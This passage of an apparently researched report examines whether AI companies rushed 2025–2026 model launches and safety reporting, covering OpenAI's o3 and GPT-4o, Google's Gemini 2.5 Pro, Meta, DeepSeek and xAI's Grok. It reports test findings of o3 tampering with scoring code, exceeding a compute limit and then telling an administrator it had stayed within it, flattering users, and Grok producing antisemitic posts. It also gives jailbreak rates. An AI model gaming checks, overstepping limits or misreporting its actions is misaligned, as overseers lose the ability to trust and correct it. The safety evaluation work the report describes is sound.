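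Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because Meta had released Llama 4 as soon as it was ready, and the companies hosting it needed several days to adjust their systems. In early 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His statement largely settles the argument about the scores, but it does not concern safety or show that Meta rushed the release.

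Nolan and Kahn reported that critics found Meta's safety information on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Meta did publish a model card with the release, which OpenAI had not done for deep research. The card described tests of whether the model would help with weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, but mostly in general terms, so readers had to take its conclusions on trust. Vague safety reporting is a more serious fault for a downloadable model than for a chatbot, because Meta cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. OpenAI can add a filter to ChatGPT or withdraw a faulty version, as it did with an update to GPT-4o that same month.

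Llama 4 looks hurried in some respects, since Meta launched it on a weekend and the hosts were unprepared. But Meta had delayed the launch at least twice, so it is not an obvious case of racing, and no insider has described safety tests that Meta cut. The report could be thin because Meta rushed the tests, or because it tested thoroughly and preferred not to describe the work.

### DeepSeek's own hurry

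DeepSeek had more reason than anyone to move quickly, because larger companies were now studying its methods. *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, cited people familiar with the company who said it had planned to release R1's successor, R2, in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible. This is the most direct report that R1 changed a launch plan, in this case DeepSeek's own. But DeepSeek did not release R2 by the end of May, and on May 28 it released an improved R1 instead.

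DeepSeek was slower to report on safety than any American firm in this episode. The January paper on R1 explained the training in detail but contained no safety report. DeepSeek added safety details in response to reviewers for the peer-reviewed version that Nature published in September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At least some of the tests must date from after R1's release, since they compare it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February.

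DeepSeek took care over safety when training R1. It used 106,000 labelled prompts to teach a scoring model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, then used the scores to train R1. Its website and app also run a filter. If a conversation contains a word on a list, the system sends it to DeepSeek's V3 model, which checks it against written safety rules. The system can withdraw the answer based on that check.

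The filter greatly affects the results. Guo and colleagues asked R1 and other models 1,120 risky questions, then repeated them inside "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

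The figures for OpenAI's models include whatever filters OpenAI applies, so the comparison with unfiltered R1 is not quite fair. It is still the relevant comparison for a downloadable model, because anyone who ran R1 on their own computers got the version in the first row unless they built a filter themselves, as DeepSeek advised. Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is true for plain questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks.

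None of this establishes that DeepSeek rushed R1. It had never published a safety report at launch, and it had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments that OpenAI, Google and Meta had made. DeepSeek may not have regarded a published safety report as part of a launch. Outsiders do not know when it chose the 20 January date or what tests it had planned, so they have no baseline for judging whether it moved faster or slower than usual.

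### Case entries

In January 2025, OpenAI still had the strongest released models on most comparisons, but R1 came so close at such a low price that OpenAI's lead was worth much less than before. OpenAI responded by releasing a stronger product quickly and reporting on it later. Meta trailed both companies and seems to have spent its time rebuilding.

| | Deep research | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI | Meta |
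| Decision date | Unknown; probably no later than 31 January 2025 | Unknown; no later than 5 April 2025 |
| Model position | Leading, but by a margin that R1 had nearly closed | Trailing |
| Market position | Dominant in chatbots, with a rival undercutting its prices | Best-known Western supplier of downloadable models, which R1 threatened |
| Trigger | Possibly R1, given Altman's promise six days earlier; Google's similar product is another candidate | Unknown; R1 probably changed the model more than the date |
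| What the firm shortened | The system card came 23 days after the launch, and some testing followed the first sales | No known cut to testing; a safety report with little detail |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for the late card (the company's own dates); weak for R1 as the reason | Weak for hurry; fairly strong for the misleading Arena score |
| Company's reply | It had tested the model before launch and owed a card only when access widened | The models came out when they were ready, and it experiments with many variants |

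- OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025: released on a schedule that OpenAI had announced before R1, with its system card on the day; not a rushed launch.
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, 29 January 2025: trailing; the holiday launch suggests a response to DeepSeek, but there is no evidence about its testing.
- DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025, and planned R2: trailing but closing; full safety results for R1 came about eight months late, and a reported attempt to hurry R2 did not produce an early release.

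## Shorter tests and missing safety reports at OpenAI and Google, spring 2025

Critics had already complained about late or thin safety reports for OpenAI's deep research and Meta's Llama 4, and the complaints increased in spring 2025. Google published its first safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with o3, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It also revised its safety framework, which now says what OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful. There is good evidence that tests got shorter and reports came late, but much weaker evidence that any particular rival's launch was the reason.

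### Days instead of months

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. One tester later said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test of a week or two would probably have missed them. The tester's account appeared in Cristina Criddle's Financial Times article of 12 April 2025, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in the blog post *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

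Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle that it had become less thorough, and that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. They cited o3, the full reasoning model OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI wanted to release it as early as the following week and had given some testers less than a week for their safety checks. The sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A person testing o3 said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "reckless".

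City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* retold the story without sources of their own, so the story counts as one report. But OpenAI did not dispute that testing took less time, which it attributed to automation and other efficiencies. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

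Automation does save time, especially when testers are looking for something rare. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A person might need weeks to supervise 300 long attempts, but computers can run them side by side. Automation helps much less with dangers nobody has thought of yet, and the GPT-4 tester's remark about the first two months seems to be about those. But GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods as they went, and by 2025 OpenAI could reuse them.

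Criddle's sources also objected to the versions that OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to test versions trained for misuse, for instance on virology data, to see whether they could help make a virus more transmissible. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that o3-mini's safety report included such a result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that companies could underestimate their models' worst risks if they skipped these tests. The tests require outside experts and special data as well as time, so OpenAI may have limited them as much to save money as to save time. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of training and that it was confident in its methods.

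A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to test checkpoints and then release a different model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions. This claim is hard for outsiders to check, and the o3 system card is not enough to confirm or refute it.

### What outside testers could do with o3

Some outsiders had far longer than a few days to test o3. Safety researchers could apply for access from 20 December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI released the model to the public 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Anyone accepted early could have studied a version of it for months, but the model changed before release. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on visual puzzles, tried a preview in December. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had since refined o3 for chat and product use, which helped it in some ways on the puzzles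 and hurt it in others.

In the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, over 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* put the evaluation at three weeks, which may include days when METR had access but had not begun. Either figure is closer to the Financial Times' "days" than to GPT-4's six months. METR's own access had still improved over the year, though other testers' may not have. It had examined GPT-4o only after launch, and it said it received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, only a week before that model's release in February.

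METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1 per cent of all attempts. In one task, which was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. It replaced the functions that measured the time, so that they recorded an implausibly fast result. An automated test that checked only the score would have counted these runs as successes. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that tests of a finished model give limited assurance, because a model might hide its abilities from testers. On that view, a longer testing window would have been useful but not enough.

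Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that o3 schemed less than o1 but still misled people. In one test, Apollo gave o3 100 units of computing credit and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. OpenAI published the finding on launch day but did not say how many days Apollo had for testing.

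The American and British government institutes for AI testing also had early access, and the British institute had access to an early version of the safeguards as well. Red-teamers tested how o3 handled images on several near-final checkpoints. OpenAI pooled their judgements in the published results, so readers cannot tell whether one checkpoint did worse than the others.

OpenAI released o3 with at least one fault it could not explain. On a set of questions about public figures, the model gave false answers 33 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for o1. OpenAI thought o3 made more claims, both right and wrong, and wrote that it needed more research to understand why. A company under less pressure might have done that research before the release, but false answers about public figures were unlikely to cause a disaster, and OpenAI disclosed them.

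OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 fell below the "High" threshold in all three of the company's categories. But OpenAI had written in its February deep research card that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed that threshold. Because the margin in biology was so small, hurried tests were riskier for o3 than they had been for GPT-4o.

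### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Nolan and Kahn noted Google's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said the announcement did not mention safety, and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory because Google had not published a model card with it.

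Critics said that this broke three sets of promises. In July 2023 Google had signed the same White House pledge as OpenAI, which covered models more powerful than the state of the art. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to publish information about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, were involved in them. Google could not easily argue that the White House pledge didn't apply, because its benchmark claims had presented the model as the kind the pledge covered.

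Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after release. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and described a "race to the bottom" on safety. He pointed out that it left out red-teaming results for dangers such as bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them but would not publish the results until every user had the model. Google's stated practice is closer to the second explanation. It wrote technical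 reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage and kept some safety findings for a separate audit, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed report per model family once the family was generally available. It added that a report on tests for dangerous abilities was "coming soon". Google removed that sentence from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May.

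The longer report appeared in late June, soon after Google removed the preview label and three months after the first release. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed Google's thresholds for acting autonomously or deceiving its overseers, according to the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of AI products. Users probably came to little harm during those three months, but they and their governments had to rely on Google's word.

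The dispute continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish reports on a fixed timetable. The original promises had no clear deadline, so Google could argue that a report three weeks or three months late still kept them. It had less of an excuse for withholding information about outside testers. In April it would not say whether either government institute had tested the model, and it did not confirm until August that the British one had.

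Google postponed its safety reporting, but the release does not clearly count as rushed, because nobody has identified a deadline it was trying to meet or a test it cancelled. The delay may have followed from Google's policy on experimental models, in which case the problem was the policy rather than haste in March.

### Why GPT-4.1 had no report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on Monday 14 April, two days before o3. It did not plan to publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", a spokesperson said in a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. When security researchers raised concerns, the company referred CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, to a 2023 statement that it would focus safety testing on models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

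For catastrophic risks this is a reasonable argument, since a model that cannot do more than one already on sale gives a terrorist little extra help. But it depends on thorough testing of the stronger model, and o3's testers were complaining that its testing was not thorough. GPT-4.1 was also better than GPT-4o, and without a report outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed any of OpenAI's thresholds.

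The argument works badly for everyday safety, because a less capable model is not necessarily better at refusing harmful requests. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's system card for o3 lists a score of 0.97 on the same test. GPT-4.1 did much better, scoring 0.96, on jailbreaks written by human testers. Developers deciding in April whether to build on the model would still have wanted to know about the low score.

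OpenAI's definition also leaves out more models when competitors are level, because a new model that only matches its best rival is not more powerful than the industry frontier. Its maker could then say that it owes no report. No one has shown that OpenAI dropped the GPT-4.1 report to meet a release date, and GPT-4.1 does not count as a rushed launch.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. By the weekend it was obvious that the model praised almost anything. It also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the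 old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

The problem arose in post-training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and combines the scores. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an invented example, an honest answer earns 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If quality counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes something similar happened when it combined several changes that had each looked good alone, which together reduced the influence of the main score that had been holding flattery in check.

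The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, but some of the company's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching emotional reliance on chatbots. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

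Another week of the same trial would probably have given OpenAI the same reassuring result. People tend to like flattery when they compare two answers, and the damage shows later, when someone has acted on bad advice. The testers had already noticed the problem, but OpenAI had no rule that let their doubts stop a launch, and its safety checks concentrated on users who meant harm, not on users the model might harm. In its review of the mistake, OpenAI did not give a deadline or competitor as a reason for going ahead. The company might have left out a commercial motive, but no insider has contradicted its account.

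Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy, and that he was worried to see the company release a model with such different goals. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when the user figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Both are sensible remedies for poor judgement, and neither requires a longer testing window, although a trial with volunteers would take some extra time.

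### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before it released o3, which was the first model it launched under the new rules. The revision allows for a competitor's conduct. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

- it must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
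- it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Kahn and Nolan described the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already done so, which seems too strong. OpenAI wrote about a high-risk system and adjusting safeguards, and it did not say that a rival's release would make its own model acceptable. Some experts welcomed the clause because it made OpenAI's intentions public, while others were alarmed.

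OpenAI could argue that safeguards on one model do little good once anyone can get the same dangerous help from another, so keeping them would drive away customers and protect almost nobody. But a second unprotected system can add to the harm because it may reach far more people than the first, particularly if it runs inside the world's most popular chatbot. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival also weakens as the rival becomes more careless, because almost any safeguard is better than none. And OpenAI would decide for itself whether the overall risk had increased, when it had an obvious interest in the answer.

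If every leading developer had such a clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry, with each firm staying only slightly stricter than the one it followed. This is more likely when competitors are closely matched, because more firms can build a high-risk model and each loses more customers by waiting. OpenAI could not have used the clause for o3, which it had rated below the high-risk level. The clause therefore explains none of the launches that spring, but it does show that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards.

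### How far a close race explains the spring

The leading companies had been closely matched since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January. Gemini 2.5 Pro then raised the state of the art on a range of tests, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Three weeks later o3 came out, and ARC Prize called one version the strongest public model it had tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought o3 was only "modestly more intelligent" than its predecessors and was more impressed by its use of tools (*o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*). Google and OpenAI both count as tied, based on their positions when they decided to launch.

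These weeks are therefore the best match so far for the idea that firms hurry most when they are level. The troubled releases came close together while the lead was changing hands, and the Financial Times' sources blamed competition. On 4 April, ten days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Altman announced that o3 would come out in "a couple of weeks" (Lam, 2025, *OpenAI o3 Released*).

The dates only partly support the idea that OpenAI rushed o3 in response to Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR published its o3 results on 16 April after 15 days of work, so it must have had the model by about 2 April, before Altman's announcement. OpenAI had also said in December that o3 would follow soon after o3-mini, so it was releasing the model later than planned. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made OpenAI less willing to wait, but nobody with inside knowledge has said so. There is even less evidence that competition explains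 Google's late report, which fits its usual treatment of experimental models.

The shorter tests had also begun before spring 2025. OpenAI gave its staff about a week to test GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave METR a week to test GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trend could be due as much to automation and a faster release schedule as to a close race. Not every closely matched firm published its safety reports late. Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, which published system cards with its models.

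OpenAI and Google were much further apart in market position than in model quality. OpenAI was defending an audience of 500 million, and Google was trying to win part of it with a better model. Both would have had reasons to release quickly even if one had been clearly ahead on benchmarks. Spring 2025 is the clearest tie in model quality among the cases up to that point, but only the Financial Times' unnamed sources connect the tie to the shorter tests, and only at OpenAI.

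### Case entries

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI | Google | OpenAI |
| Decision date | Unknown; no later than 4 April 2025 | Unknown; no later than 25 March 2025 | Unknown; no later than 24 April 2025 |
| Model position | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Market position | Dominant in chatbots | Dominant in search; behind ChatGPT in chatbots | Dominant in chatbots |
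| Trigger | General competitive pressure, according to insiders; no particular rival's launch established | Unknown | None known; good results from a trial with users |
| What the firm shortened | Time for testers, some of whom had less than a week; METR spent 15 days on earlier checkpoints | Safety reporting: a six-page card after 22 days and a full report after three months; no known cut to testing | No known cut to testing; OpenAI went ahead despite some testers' doubts |
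| Strength of evidence | Strong for shorter tests (eight insiders, and OpenAI's reply); moderate for competition as the reason | Strong for the late report (Google's own dates); weak for hurry | Strong for the error of judgement (OpenAI's review); none for a deadline |
| Company's reply | Automation made testing faster, and the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released model | It tested the model before release and kept its commitments | It made "the wrong call" and would let problems of behaviour block future launches |

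- OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025: tied; no safety report, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model; no evidence that a date was the reason, so not a rushed launch.

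## xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and the Grok releases that followed

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. It took six weeks to publish its first safety information on the model, compared with three weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The day before the release, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owns. The following winter, X users generated about three million sexualised images with Grok in eleven days. xAI was trying to catch up with older companies, but it also loosened some safeguards on purpose, which hurry does not explain well.

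### Two years to the front of some tests

Musk founded xAI in 2023, several years behind its rivals, according to the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). He wanted a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, in contrast to competitors he considered "woke". Two years later, xAI presented Grok 4 in a late-night livestream as the best model on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). An independent test by ARC Prize gave the claim some support. Grok 4 scored 15.9 per cent on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, nearly double the previous best score by a commercial model, as *Musk's Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise* reported.

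Before Grok 4, xAI's best released model was Grok 3, which by July was behind o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on most comparisons, though not by much. The launch brought xAI close to the front. Grok was much further behind in users, ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps.

### The posts of 8 July

In late June Musk complained that Grok was too "woke" and promised to retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. Over the 4 July weekend xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies to X users and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100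 times in an hour, a group of American lawmakers wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

xAI blamed a different set of instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that the chatbot relied on, and the update brought old, discarded instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in an apology that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduced.

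If xAI's account is right, the posts are evidence of how it tested changes to a product already in use, not of how it tested Grok 4. Asking a few dozen provocative questions would probably have exposed the fault before the update reached X, but xAI evidently did not ask them or did not act on the answers. Willison quoted the software developer Ian Bicking, who argued that xAI's approach to safety must have been looser in general, because a change of prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism.

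Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought Grok's antisemitic posts probably came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. If so, the posts were part of the launch, but xAI's explanation contradicts her theory and no insider has backed it.

Grok 4 had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. The joke was a day old at launch, so earlier tests could not have found the first fault, but testers who asked about a political controversy might have noticed the searches for Musk's views. xAI corrected both faults by editing the prompt.

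### Six weeks without a system card

xAI did not publish a system card with Grok 4, and it had not published one for earlier versions either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company did not answer when she asked whether a card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek customarily published such reports, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* relayed. This was generous to DeepSeek, which had not yet published R1's safety results.

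Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. But xAI, like Google, had promised in Seoul to report on its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. xAI tested the model's dangerous knowledge with safeguards removed, and the model scored well above human experts on the biology tests. xAI had suggested limits for several of the same tests six months earlier, in a draft of its safety framework.

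| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 (developer version) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory skills (VCT) | 15% | 60% | 22.1% |
| Finding mistakes in biology protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | 38.4% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | not given |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | below 50% | 43% | not given |

These scores do not show that xAI broke the draft's limits. The draft used the scores to check whether safeguards were adequate, so the biology and hacking limits presumably applied to a model with its safeguards on. The comparison with experts is also rough, because xAI used only the text questions from the virology test. But xAI was relying on the safeguards to prevent misuse of the abilities these scores measured. It reported in the card that Grok 4 with safeguards answered almost none of the harmful requests, and that filters blocked help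 with biological and chemical weapons.

xAI did not say when it had installed those filters, and its results were for the versions "now available" in August. Barak had remarked in July that even the easily manipulated R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", implying that Grok 4 often needed none. Both descriptions could be accurate if xAI strengthened the safeguards after the launch. Testers who found expert-level virology skills before 9 July would have had a strong reason to wait for the filters, so the missing dates matter more than the missing report.

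xAI relied mainly on the system prompt to prevent lying and political bias, and the prompt also contained much of the refusal policy. A system prompt is quick and easy to change. This safeguard had failed on X in July, when a coding mistake replaced one set of instructions with another.

### The safety framework and its limits

xAI (2025) posted its draft framework on 10 February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, so xAI could argue that it did not cover Grok 4. The company missed its 10 May deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It published the final version on 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 card.

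In the final framework, xAI set two limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. xAI's draft had called safeguards adequate "only if" a model's scores stayed within the limits. xAI dropped that sentence and wrote instead that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release. It also presented Grok's public use on X as an "accelerant" for finding risks, which makes X's users part of the testing.

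AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the MASK limit is a poor gauge of loss-of-control risk, because the test measures whether a model lies under pressure, not whether it pursues its own goals. A model can also pass even if it is rarely honest, since evasive answers do not count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in 14 per cent.

xAI exceeded even this limit within a week or so. The dishonesty rate of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, was 71.9 per cent, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted in a postscript. xAI reasoned that few people would use the model as a general assistant and that it was less capable than Grok 4. Those are arguments for a different limit, and xAI could have written them into the framework a few days earlier. No outside deadline seems to have forced the release.

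### Undressing people in photographs

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could post a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. Users asked it to put real women in transparent or tiny bikinis, or in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they are similar in scale.

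X limited image generation to paying accounts on 9 January and restricted edits that undressed real people on 14 January. The separate Grok app still made such pictures, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The worst of it lasted a little over two weeks, but in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported.

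Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). California and the European Commission also opened investigations. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had broken the law and that X's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). An EU ban on tools for undressing people in pictures took effect in December 2026, but in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) questioned whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce its existing ones.

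The Post's investigation, which drew on company documents and more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, gives the best evidence that xAI loosened its safeguards to gain users. Musk had been pressing for a new measure of success, "user active seconds", meaning the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI had once told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that rule, and one person was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. Staff who trained the chatbot had to sign a waiver agreeing to work with disturbing content.

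Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers early on that Grok's image tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. One worker estimated that from the spring of 2025 the image generator fulfilled about 90 per cent of requests to undress someone, and an X post about such requests drew 27 million views that June. xAI thus had six months to fix the problem before it gave the tool to everyone on X. In November its model card for Grok 4.1 described filters against child sexual abuse material, but these applied to the language model, and the image tools evidently let such requests through.

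Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok refused illegal requests. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, alleging deliberately weak safeguards, the company said it had acted promptly and blamed users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Blaming users is hard to reconcile with the worker's 90 per cent figure, because users don't need to circumvent safeguards if their requests usually succeed.

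### Safety reports after Grok 4

xAI's reporting became more punctual after the criticism. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) carries the date of that model's release, 19 September, and so does xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), 17 November. The content changed less. For Grok 4.1, and again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company reused its refusal test from Grok 4, which consists of single questions and cannot catch lapses in longer conversations like GPT-4o's.

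New laws may have influenced xAI as much as critics did. In December 2025 xAI replaced its framework with one written to comply with California's frontier AI law, and in June 2026 it revised the new framework to refer to the EU's code of practice.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the AI business now operates as SpaceXAI. On 28 June Musk said that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and that a new model trained from scratch would follow every month for the rest of the year (IANS, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). Grok 4.5 was public by 9 July (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Eleven days is a short time for testing, though internal testing may have begun earlier. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is far longer than the seven pages on Grok 4 and includes tests for child safety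 and self-harm.

SpaceXAI went back to publishing a few paragraphs on safety with Grok 4.7, on 21 September 2026. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described an "entirely new safeguard stack" and gave a few results, mostly from benchmarks the company chose itself, without linking to a model card.

### Haste or preference

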